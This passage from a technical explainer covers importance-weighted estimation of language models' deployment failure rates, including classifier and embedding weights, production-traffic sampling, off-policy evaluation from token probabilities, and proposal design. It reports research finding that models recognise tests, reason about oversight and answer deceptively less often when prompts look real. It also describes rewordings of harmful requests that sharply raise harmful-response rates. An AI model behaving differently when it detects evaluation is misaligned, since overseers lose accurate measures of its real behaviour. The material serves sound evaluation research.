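
The odds on the left are therefore the prompt weight times n_p/n_q. The ratio n_p/n_q is the same for every prompt, so it cancels in the self-normalised estimate. The deployment prompts need no responses or judge verdicts, so anyone with access to the logs can collect a large sample fairly easily.

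A classifier can memorise its training prompts and become overconfident about them, so it should score only test prompts it wasn't trained on. The usual solution is cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others.

Sorting prompts well is not enough, because the weights depend on the probabilities themselves. A score of 0.99 gives odds of 99, and a score of 0.999 gives odds of 999. Few classifiers are reliable enough to distinguish the two, yet one such prompt could dominate the estimate. Chen and colleagues compared slices with a classifier trained on the full features of each sample. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points:

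| Task | No weights | Classifier odds | Slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs, with more blurry ones in the target (ResNet-50 models) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Toxic comments, with a different mix of groups mentioned | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Logical relations between sentences, from one genre to many | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| The same, with two answer classes instead of three | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

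The classifier did best when only the mix of groups had changed. When the sentences came from new genres, it helped little, and in the two-class version it did worse than using no weights.

The method fails when the classifier can easily tell test prompts from deployment prompts, because nearly all test prompts then get weights close to zero. This may be common. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of traditional evaluation as tests, against 5.4% of production conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

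If this verdict were the only slice, a test prompt judged to be real use would have a weight of 0.946/0.011, or 86, and any other test prompt would have a weight of 0.054/0.989, or 0.05. Out of 1,000 test prompts, 11 would then account for 95% of the total weight. A classifier given only the prompts may separate the two sources less sharply than one given whole transcripts, but the weight would still be concentrated on a few test prompts.

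### Density ratios on embeddings

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Random Walk*, use embeddings to compare language models across subjects, because treating every distinct prompt as its own category is infeasible. They use cross-fitted importance weights to extend their method to a new mix of prompts. In their example, general questions about sport are collected to predict preferences among users who ask about particular sports.

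The evaluator can train the classifier from the previous section on the embeddings or estimate the density ratio directly. Kernel mean matching, for instance, weights the test prompts so that their average features match those of the deployment prompts. Either way, the evaluator needs many prompts from both sources, because embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions and any one region contains few examples.

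The true ratio may also have no upper limit. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, get around this by comparing deployment with a mixture of the two sources. If a fraction α of the mixture comes from deployment, the relative ratio is

φ = w/(αw + 1 − α),

which can never exceed 1/α. They estimate φ, cap it and convert it back with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). In fact αφ is the probability that an ideal classifier would assign to deployment if a fraction α of its training prompts came from there. The conversion is therefore just as sensitive near the top as classifier odds are. With α at one half, φ = 1.90 gives a weight of 19 and φ = 1.98 gives 99. The cap prevents extreme weights, but it also gives too little weight to the deployment prompts that the test set covers worst.

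An evaluator can make the result less dependent on the weights by adding a prediction of failure. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, study classifiers, but one step of their method estimates an average outcome in a target population, which has the same form as a failure rate. Let m(x) be a predicted probability of failure, fitted to the test results. The estimate is the average of m over the deployment prompts plus the weighted average of f − m over the test prompts. Its expected error is

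E_q[(true weight − estimated weight) · (m − true failure probability)].

The errors in the weights and the predictions multiply, so if every weight and every prediction is within 10% of its true value, the estimated failure rate is off by at most 1%, apart from sampling noise. If the estimate used only the weights, it could be off by 10%.

### When the chance of failure changes

All of these methods assume covariate shift, so each prompt must be as likely to cause a failure in the test as in deployment. Chen and colleagues call this requirement the absence of concept drift, and Shi and colleagues call it transportability.

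For a fixed model, the assumption holds automatically if x includes everything that affects the response, such as the system prompt, earlier messages, tool results and sampling settings. In practice, the evaluator computes weights from much less information, such as the prompt's category, slices or embedding. The evaluator must then assume that, on prompts that match in this information, the model has the same average failure rate in the test set and in deployment.

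A model that behaves differently when it detects a test breaks this assumption. Weights based on subject matter leave the estimate biased, because a test question about chemistry and a user's question about chemistry fall into the same category. A classifier could detect the cues that reveal a test, but it would then assign almost no weight to the test prompts, leaving a tiny effective sample.

There is good evidence that models detect tests. Williams and colleagues found "metagaming", meaning reasoning about the oversight process, in 62% to 76% of GPT-5.2 samples from two groups of alignment evaluations, compared with 0.12% of production conversations. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, this awareness has already influenced the results of some evaluations.

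It's harder to say how much behaviour changes as a result. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite 371 role-playing prompts to sound more like real use. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points. Deceptive answers fell by 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B but by only 3 points for GPT-OSS 20B, a change that was not statistically significant. Testing with the original prompts would have made the models look more deceptive than they are in deployment.

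But the rewriting sometimes changed the task as well as the style. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague, while in the rewrite a user asks the model for advice on doing so. A model might refuse the second request for reasons unrelated to recognising a test. The experiment shows that failure rates depend heavily on how a scenario is presented, but the size of the effect is weak evidence about test recognition in particular.

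The most direct check is to run the model on a random sample of deployment prompts and compare failure rates within each category with those on the test prompts. In the three-category example, this check matters most for ordinary prompts, where it is also hardest. Detecting a doubling of their failure rate from 0.5% to 1% would take roughly 4,700 ordinary prompts from each source, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. An evaluator with that many deployment prompts could count the failures directly, with a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points instead of 0.28. About 80 adversarial prompts from each source would distinguish a failure rate of 40% from one of 20%, but adversarial prompts contribute only 0.04 percentage points to the estimate.

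An easier check is to write the same request in both a test-like and a natural form and compare the results, as long as someone confirms that the request itself hasn't changed. An evaluator can also apply the weights to an older model whose failure rate in deployment is known.

### How much the wording matters

Most weighting methods would treat two wordings of the same request as identical, but Angell and colleagues found that the probability of failure can differ between them by several orders of magnitude. They had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and estimated the probability of a harmful response to each version. The rewordings generally kept the meaning and used no jailbreak tricks. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of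 the 25 rewordings.

These examples compare an original with the worst of 25 alternatives, so they overstate the effect of a typical rewording. The smallest estimates are also doubtful, because under-coverage could make them far too low. The high estimates are more reliable, because harmful responses appeared sooner when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewrites with the highest estimates.

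This sensitivity to wording can bias a weighted estimate only if dangerous wordings appear in a slice's test prompts in a different proportion than in users' prompts. Researchers who write test prompts may well phrase things differently from users, and weights based on subject or meaning don't correct for that.

Differences in failure rate between wordings also make small test sets noisy. If one of 26 wordings fails 28% of the time and the rest almost never do, the average failure rate is about 1.1%, and an evaluator who tests five wordings at random has a four in five chance of missing the one that often fails. For a fixed number of responses, using many different prompts once each is therefore better than sampling a few prompts repeatedly.

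### Predicting the worst unseen prompt

A developer may also want to know whether deployment will include a prompt that reliably causes failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the highest failure probability among tens of thousands of prompts from a sample of 100 to 1,000:

1. Estimate the failure probability P of each prompt in the sample.
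2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log P).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score is roughly linear in the score once the score is high enough.

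Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 90,000 prompts to simulate deployment. The forecast of the worst prompt's failure probability was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

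Measuring P by repeated sampling is expensive, so most of these tests used a substitute: the probability that the model produces one particular harmful sentence. That takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a possible remedy, and Angell and colleagues applied it, estimating the probability of any response that the judge considers harmful. If S(τ) is the share of prompts whose failure probability is above a threshold τ, then

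chance that at least one of n prompts is above τ = 1 − (1 − S(τ))^n.

If one prompt in 1,000 is above the threshold, for example, the chance of meeting at least one among 1,000 prompts is 63%.

They divided their 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to estimate S(τ), and predicted the worst case in the other 70%. The predictions were close to the actual results at several thresholds. However, the set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so nearly every request in the second part also had a version in the first. The result shows that the method can predict the worst case among new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for unfamiliar ones.

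Both papers test their forecasts with evaluation and deployment prompts from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, an evaluator could estimate S(τ) by weighting the prompts and replacing the failure indicator with an indicator of whether the prompt's failure probability is above τ. Errors in the weights would then cause errors in the forecast. If the weighted estimate of the share were one in 1,000 but the true share were one in 2,000, the correct chance would be 39% instead of 63%.

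### Sampling from production traffic

A laboratory with its own logs can avoid most of these difficulties by drawing prompts from real traffic. Williams and colleagues do this for their forecasts at OpenAI, choosing user messages uniformly at random from the earlier model's conversations. They don't reweight the messages, so they assume the next model will receive much the same traffic as the last one.

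That assumption worked fairly well for GPT-5.4. The effect of changing traffic alone was measured by running GPT-5.4 in the same test environment on prompts from its own deployment and on prompts from GPT-5.2's. Without the differences between the test environment and production, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with the actual maximum of 21. Better prompt weights could have reduced only the error caused by the change in traffic.

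Across 60 combinations of model and failure category, the simulation's forecasts correlated strongly with the rates later seen in production (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Much of that correlation arises because some kinds of failure are consistently more common than others. A tougher test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful in the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the smaller error in 8 of them.

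Williams and colleagues also tried to predict production rates from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation by fitting a separate curve for each category to the results of three earlier models. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories. It also correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases with large changes, while the test-set results did so in 7. Real traffic seems to be a better starting point than difficult prompts with a correction, although the correction was unlikely to work well with only three data points per curve.

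Traffic also changes after release. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) calls this "natural prompt distribution shift" and trains 81 models to study its effect on performance. In the OpenAI data, a typical category's failure rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent traffic may be the best source. An evaluator who needs a larger sample could draw prompts from a longer period and weight them to match the latest category shares.

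The same approach can work for agents that use tools, but the evaluator has to reproduce the tools as well as the prompts. For OpenAI employees' coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. The roughly 120,000 prompts were again a uniform sample without weights.

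A sample of real conversations may not represent deployment traffic. For example, OpenAI's LASER system uses classifiers on embeddings to find conversations that are especially valuable for safety evaluation. To estimate the deployment failure rate from these conversations, an evaluator needs to know how likely each one was to be selected and weight it accordingly. Williams and colleagues mention a similar method as future work for failures too rare to appear in a uniform sample, in which the evaluator deliberately skews the sample and then corrects for the skew.

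## Weighting one model's responses to judge another model

Labelling responses by hand is expensive, so an evaluator may want to reuse the labels people gave to an older model's responses. Importance weights make this possible in principle, with the old model as the proposal q and the new model as the target p. If the prompts already match deployment, the weight of a response is p(y | x)/q(y | x). Language models assign a probability to every token, so an evaluator can calculate this ratio instead of estimating it. But for a long response the ratio is a product of hundreds of factors, so small differences between the models, or small errors in the probabilities, can compound and make the estimate useless.

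### From token probabilities to a weight

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Let p_t and q_t be the probabilities of token t under the new and the old model. Then

log w = Σ (log p_t − log q_t).

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take each log q_t from the old system's logs.
2. Feed the prompt and the old response to the new model and read off log p_t for each token. This is called teacher forcing, because the model has to follow the given text instead of choosing its own tokens.
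3. Add up the differences, including the one for the token that ends the response.
4. Subtract the largest log-weight in the sample from all of them, to avoid numerical overflow, and exponentiate. The subtraction multiplies every weight by the same constant, which cancels in the self-normalised estimate.

If the new model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the old model gives them 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4, the weight is 1.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.625.

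Many evaluators can't carry out step 2. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer teacher forcing for their chat models. They found only one company hosting open-weight models, Fireworks AI, that supported it reliably.

### Sampling settings

The weights must use the probabilities with which the systems choose tokens, and these depend on the sampling settings. At temperature T, a system chooses each token with probability proportional to its probability at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, they become 0.94 and 0.06. If the new model will run at 0.5 but the evaluator uses its probabilities at temperature 1, each appearance of the rarer token inflates the weight by a factor of 3.4, and three appearances inflate it by a factor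 of 39. The error differs between responses, so self-normalising doesn't remove it.

Landesberg and Narayan generated their responses at temperature 0.7 and treated the teacher-forced probabilities as exact, which is right only if the scoring service also applied a temperature of 0.7. A temperature mismatch cannot be corrected afterwards from the logged probability of the chosen token alone, because the adjustment depends on the probabilities of all the other tokens at that step.

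Top-p sampling can leave large gaps in coverage because it samples only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability such as 0.95. If the old system used it and the new one doesn't, some of the new model's responses could never have appeared in the logs. If the new model has a 2% chance at each step of picking a token the old system had excluded, only 0.98^400, or 0.03%, of its 400-token responses were possible under the old system. The self-normalised estimate would then converge to the failure rate among that 0.03%. Logs made at temperature 0 have even less coverage, since they contain only one possible response to each prompt.

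### Numerical differences between systems

Two systems can run the same model on the same text and return different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces this to differences in low-level code and in the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers round after each addition, and the order can change with the number of requests the system is handling at once. With Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, the average gap between two systems was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1.0 in log-probability, which means the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

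Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), on about 12 million tokens from each of two models. The gap's standard deviation was 0.10 for an ordinary model and 0.29 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Rounding differences can change which sub-networks the model uses, and the two systems used different ones in an average of 3.7 of 24 layers.

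A gap of ε in a token's log-odds changes the log-weight by only about (1 − p)ε, where p is the token's probability, so tokens the model is nearly certain of change it very little. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, Yu and colleagues' figures for tokens at different levels of certainty imply a standard deviation in the log-weight of about 0.09 per token for the mixture-of-experts model and nearer 0.03 for the ordinary model.

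Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by recording each token's probability during sampling instead of recalculating it later. The recorded value is the probability the system actually used to choose the token, so it belongs in the denominator. For the numerator, they should score the response on the software that will serve the new model. Exact agreement between systems is also possible. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes a system that fixes the order of every addition and matches the training software bit for bit, though it runs somewhat slower.

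A simple test is to treat the old model as the new one and score its own responses again. Every weight should be 1, so any spread comes from the scoring.

### The effect of length

If each token adds independent noise with standard deviation s to the log-weight, L tokens give a standard deviation of σ = s√L. With s = 0.1 and 400 tokens, σ is 2. The sum of many small independent terms is roughly bell-shaped, so the weight is roughly lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If m is the average log-weight, then

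E_q[w] = exp(m + σ²/2) and E_q[w²] = exp(2m + 2σ²).

The effective sample size as a share of n is therefore about

(E_q[w])²/E_q[w²] = exp(−σ²) = exp(−s²L).

| Response length in tokens | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94% | 78% | 37% |
| 100 | 78% | 37% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 37% | 1.8% | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 0.005% | practically zero |

At s = 0.1, 10,000 responses of 400 tokens are worth about 183 equally weighted ones, and every 69 additional tokens halve that number.

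Real differences between models can easily be larger than this. In some of Yu and colleagues' training runs, the model that generated the responses was at most two small updates behind the one that scored them. The responses averaged about 290 tokens, and 95% of the whole-response weights were below 0.5 or above 2. Under the lognormal model, this spread corresponds to a σ of about 3 and an effective sample size of less than 0.01% of n.

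Scoring errors also cause bias when responses differ in length. Errors that average zero in the log-weight still raise the average weight, because exponentiating enlarges positive errors more than it shrinks negative ones. With s = 0.1, such errors multiply the average weight of 400-token responses by exp(2) = 7.4 and that of 100-token responses by exp(0.5) = 1.6. This overweights the long responses by a factor of about 4.5 relative to the short ones. If the model fails more often in long responses, the estimated failure rate will be too high.

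Some training methods keep their updates stable by dividing the log-weight by the number of tokens, which makes the weight the geometric mean of the token ratios. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this introduces a length-dependent bias, and *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) argues that the results are no longer correct importance weights. If every token ratio is 1.01, the true weight is 2.7 for a response of 100 tokens and 53 for one of 400, but the length-normalised weight is 1.01 for both. If an evaluation used such nearly equal weights, its estimate would stay close to the old model's failure rate however much the new model differed.

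### Off-policy evaluation

Reweighting one system's logs to evaluate another is called off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as which advertisement to show. For a language model, the action is the whole response. The logs record outcomes only for the actions that the first system took.

*The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) proposed the self-normalised estimate for choosing a new policy from such logs. It was meant to prevent what they called propensity overfitting, in which a policy looks good because of its weights instead of its outcomes.

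In their example, there are k possible inputs and k outputs, and the old policy chooses outputs at random. The loss is −2 for the correct output and −1 for any other, so no policy can have an average loss below −2. A policy that repeats the logged output for every input in the logs chooses each of these outputs with probability 1, while the old policy chose them with probability 1/k, so every weight is k. If no input occurs twice, the plain estimate of the new policy's loss is −k or lower. With 1,000 inputs, this useless policy appears to have a loss of at most −1,000. The self-normalised estimate is an average of the observed losses, so it stays between −2 and −1.

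The plain estimate of a failure rate favours models that are unlikely to produce the logged responses. If an evaluator compares 100 system prompts and chooses the one with the lowest plain estimate, the winner may just be one that makes all the logged responses unlikely. A model that would never produce any of them has an estimated failure rate of zero. Self-normalising removes this advantage because it divides by the sum of the weights, which shrinks too. If every weight is zero, the estimate is undefined.

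Swaminathan and Joachims also suggest checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 if the weights are exact. In the example it is k. Even with self-normalised estimates, the winner of a large comparison may have won because of a few heavily weighted successes, so the evaluator should test it again on fresh data.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan tested these methods on language models. They took 5,000 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models, and kept the 4,961 for which they could obtain all the probabilities they needed. Five systems answered each prompt:

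- Llama 3.3 70B, whose responses served as the logs
- the same model and system prompt with a different random seed
- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a version of Llama 3.3 70B told to confuse and mislead the user

Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score every response for quality and treated its scores as the truth. The cheaper GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. They calibrated it by converting its scores to GPT-5's scale, using GPT-5's scores for 5% to 100% of the responses. They compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes and five shares of responses labelled by GPT-5, with 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 16,250 runs. The table shows how often five of the estimators ranked a pair of systems correctly, and their typical error on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors exclude the misleading system.

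| Method | Pairs in the right order | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Old responses, self-normalised weights | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Old responses, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Fresh responses, uncalibrated judge | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Fresh responses, calibrated judge | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Old and fresh responses combined (doubly robust) | 94.1% | 0.026 |

Self-normalised weighting did worse than chance, since guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. All the runs drew on the same 4,961 prompts, and a few heavily weighted responses may have distorted the ranking in the same way each time. Most of the improvement came from using fresh responses, since even the uncalibrated judge reached 90.9% with them. Adding the weighted old responses to the fresh ones gave no benefit.

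The clearest sign of trouble is the result for the second copy of Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights should all have been 1 but had an effective sample size of only 26% of n. Under the lognormal model, that implies a standard deviation of 1.16 in the log-weight, or about 0.06 per token for responses of 400 tokens. A mistake in the temperature can't explain this, because it would have affected both copies equally and cancelled. Landesberg and Narayan attribute it to inconsistent results from the scoring service and rounding errors. For the other three systems, the effective sample size was below 1% of n, or roughly 20 to 35 responses.

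They then tried to stabilise the weights by replacing each one with a smoothed value that depends only on the judge's score. The method fits one curve that rises with the score and one that falls, can also include a constant weight of 1, and combines them to minimise the estimate's variance. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%, but the ranking was still no better than guessing.

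This is probably because smoothing removed most of the correction along with the noise. If all the weights are close to 1, every system's estimate is close to the average score of the logged responses. That would also explain the small error of 0.025, because the systems behind that figure had similar true scores. The curves could hardly have recovered the correct weights anyway, because the raw weights contained only as much information as a few dozen responses.

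### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan offer another explanation, based on a lower limit for the standard error. Let R be a set of responses that are typical of the new model. A response falls in R with probability α if it comes from the new model and β if it comes from the old one. Then

standard error ≥ σ_R · (α/√β) · √(1 + χ²)/√n.

Here σ_R is the smallest standard deviation in R that a single response's score would show if the judge scored it repeatedly, and χ² measures how uneven the weights are within R. The proof takes three steps:

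1. A response's weight is fixed, so any noise in its score is multiplied by w. The variance of w times the score is therefore at least σ_R² times the part of E_q[w²] that comes from R.
2. The average weight of logged responses in R is α/β, so their average squared weight is (α/β)²(1 + χ²).
3. A share β of logged responses is in R, so R contributes α²(1 + χ²)/β to E_q[w²]. Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the bound.

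This is correct for the plain estimate with exact weights, but it doesn't establish that poor coverage caused the failure. If the judge always gives the same response the same score, as many judges of failure do, σ_R and the bound are both zero. GPT-5's scores contained some randomness, but Landesberg and Narayan scored each response only once, so the size of σ_R is unknown.

The coverage term is also small. The paper defines R using the average log-probability per token under the new model, so that α is 0.9. The table splits the paper's figure for the total increase in the bound into the part due to coverage, 0.9/√β, and the part due to uneven weights.

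| System | Logged responses in R | Total increase | Due to coverage | Due to uneven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different seed | 79.6% | 1.9× | 1.0× | 1.9× |
| Different system prompt | 49.4% | 60.5× | 1.3× | 47× |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 23.8× | 2.1× | 12× |
| Told to mislead | 25.6% | 37.6× | 1.8× | 21× |

The different system prompt had the best coverage of the last three and the largest total increase. Nearly all of that increase came from uneven weights, a problem already visible in the raw effective sample size.

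The bound doesn't apply to the stabilised weights either, because the proof requires w to equal p/q. An evaluator can always reduce the standard error by making the weights more equal, but this adds bias. Landesberg and Narayan argue that stabilising would have improved the ranking more if scoring errors had been the only problem, but smoothing can't restore information that the errors have destroyed. They acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of scoring errors and poor coverage.

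They recommend using logs only if at least 70% of the logged responses fall in R. Logs can meet this threshold and still be useless. For example, if the old system was the same model at temperature 0, nearly all its responses would have high probabilities and fall in R, but the logs would contain only one possible response per prompt.

Landesberg and Narayan also argue that β shrinks exponentially with length, even when the weights are exact. In their simulation, β fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400 for medium and large differences between models. It did not collapse like this on the real responses, where it was between 19% and 49%. The conclusion that long responses are hard to reweight is still sound, but the lognormal calculation supports it better.

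### Choosing between old logs and fresh responses

An evaluator who can run the new model should normally draw fresh responses. Suppose a company has a million judged responses of 400 tokens each, and s is 0.1. After weighting, they give an estimate about as precise as 18,000 fresh responses would. Scoring the million responses means passing at least 400 million tokens through the new model, while generating and judging 18,000 fresh ones would take about 32 million tokens at Broadwater's 1,800 per sample.

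Old logs are more useful when the outputs are short. Even if s is 0.3, a five-token answer keeps an effective sample size of 64% of n. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) weights a health coach's choice of tool and style instead of its full text, and at most 0.29% of the weights reached the cap of 50. The pilot had only 23 sessions, and the study doesn't claim to estimate long-term effects. A short answer that follows long reasoning doesn't have this advantage, because the weight has to include the reasoning.

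If the opening of a response determines whether it is a failure, the evaluator can also leave the remaining tokens out of the weight. Their ratios average 1 for any opening, so omitting them adds no bias and reduces the variance. For example, if a model always refuses or complies within 20 tokens, the weight needs only those 20. In Landesberg and Narayan's simulation, the score depended only on the first token, but the weights covered the whole response. As responses got longer, the tokens that had no effect on the score increased the error by a factor of 20 to 50.

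Reweighting can also work for nearly identical models, such as a version with slightly compressed parameters. Landesberg and Narayan suggest requiring an effective sample size of at least 30% of n. For 400-token responses, this requires s, including scoring errors, to be below about 0.055. Their second copy of Llama 3.3 70B would have failed this test.

Sometimes fresh responses are impossible to get. If the model to be evaluated has been retired, its developer can't generate new responses or score old ones, so reweighting is possible only if someone saved its probabilities for another model's responses. In medicine, nobody can safely try an untested treatment policy on patients, so *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) had to rely on the records of 500 patients. The effective sample size for its two language-model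 policies was about 2, with one patient holding roughly two-thirds of the total weight, even though the method capped extreme ratios at each step. The records therefore gave little information about those policies.

Agents raise a similar difficulty, because a session's weight is the product of the weights for all its actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on the old agent's logs and runs the new agent inside it. This avoids the weights, but the estimate then depends on how accurately the simulator predicts the results of actions the old agent rarely took.

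If human labels are the main expense, the evaluator can combine existing labels on an old model's responses with fresh responses from the new model. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses automated judges to score the new responses and the labelled old responses to correct the judges' errors. It weights the old responses so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones in an embedding space. This requires no token probabilities, but it assumes that the judges make similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose could have almost the same embedding, even though only one is dangerous.

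A more direct check is to label some of the new model's responses. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per model. In their experiment, this kind of check showed that the calibrated judge overrated the misleading system by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check works well for average quality, but 200 responses are far too few to measure the rate of a rare failure.

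## Choosing where to sample so that failures appear

An evaluator who can run the model can choose a proposal that makes failures common, such as an altered copy of the model. But the proposal must raise the probability of every kind of failure by a similar factor, or the estimate can be badly wrong while looking precise.

### The ideal proposal for the plain estimate

The plain estimate has zero variance only if wf equals its average, μ, for every sample. Every sample must then be a failure with weight p/q = μ, so the ideal proposal is

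q*(z) = p(z) f(z)/μ,

which makes every possible failure 1/μ times as likely as in deployment. Although nobody can use it directly, it shows what to aim for.

Yang and colleagues separate the two ways in which a real proposal falls short. Let r be the share of samples that fail, and let D be the variance of the weights among the failing samples, divided by the square of their average. Then

variance = (μ²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

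The first term is large when failures are still scarce. The second is large when the proposal favours some failures over others.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer outright in 1 of every 100,000 responses and wraps one in a story in 9 of every 100,000, so μ is 1 in 10,000. Two proposals both fail about half the time:

| | Deployment | Even proposal | Uneven proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright answers | 0.001% | 5% | 50% |
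| Answers in a story | 0.009% | 45% | 0.009% |
| Weight of an outright answer | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Weight of an answer in a story | 1 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Term in square brackets | 9,999 | 1 | 8,999 |

With 1,000 samples, the even proposal has a relative standard error of 3.2%, while the uneven one is barely better than direct sampling. About 91% of 1,000-sample sets from the uneven proposal contain no story. The estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, ten times too low, with an apparent relative standard error of 3.2%. If one story appears, its weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, ten times too high. The sample contains about 500 failures under either proposal, so counting failures would not reveal either error.

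For a self-normalised estimate, the best share of failures is one half instead of 100%, but the failures still need similar weights.

This is hard with a language model because it can fail in so many ways. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and can produce about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. Because token ratios multiply, a phrasing gets a weight of about 1,000 if the proposal makes each of its ten tokens half as likely as the original model does. A proposal can also fail in ways the original model rarely does, which raises r but leaves the original model's usual failures undersampled.

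### Defensive mixtures

A simple safeguard is to draw part of the sample from the deployment distribution itself, which Owen calls a defensive mixture. If a share α of the samples comes from p and the rest from q, the weight is

w = p/(αp + (1 − α)q) ≤ 1/α.

With α = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10, however poor q is. For a failure indicator, the variance bound that Owen gives works out to

variance ≤ μ(1 − αμ)/(αn),

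which is roughly the variance of direct sampling with αn samples. The safeguard is cheap. If q happened to be ideal, mixing in 10% of deployment samples would raise the relative standard error from zero to about 1% at n = 1,000.

The protection is weak for rare failures, however. If the uneven proposal never produced stories, drawing 10% of samples from deployment would make the estimate consistent again. But the first story would appear only after about 111,000 samples on average, and it would have a weight of 10.

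A better defence is to sample from a mixture with one component for each known kind of failure. Owen cites an electrical grid with about 5,000 ways to fail. In the example, one component could make outright answers more likely and another could do the same for stories. The denominator of the weight should be the probability of the sample under the whole mixture, Σ α_j q_j. Dividing by only the component that produced the sample saves computation, but it increases the variance and is unbiased only if every component covers every failure. The components can also serve as control variates. This approach doesn't help with failures that the evaluator hasn't thought of.

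With a language model, it matters a lot whether the evaluator mixes whole responses or single tokens. To mix whole responses, the evaluator picks the target model with probability α and the altered model otherwise, and the chosen model writes the entire response. Every response is then sampled with at least α times its deployment probability, so its importance weight is at most 1/α.

To mix at every token, the evaluator averages the two models' next-token probabilities at each step, giving the target model a share α. Each token has at least α times its target probability, so a response of L tokens has at least α^L times its target probability. The weight can therefore be as large as

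(1/α)^L.

With equal shares and 100 tokens, that limit is about 10^30. Even with α = 0.9, it is about 2 × 10^18 for 400 tokens. A response reaches the limit if the altered model assigns zero probability to every one of its tokens.

Token-level mixing still helps bring the proposal closer to the target. An evaluator can use the token-level mixture as q for nine-tenths of the responses and have the target model alone write the rest. This requires each response's probability under both models, which the weights already require.

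### Selecting a proposal by cross-entropy

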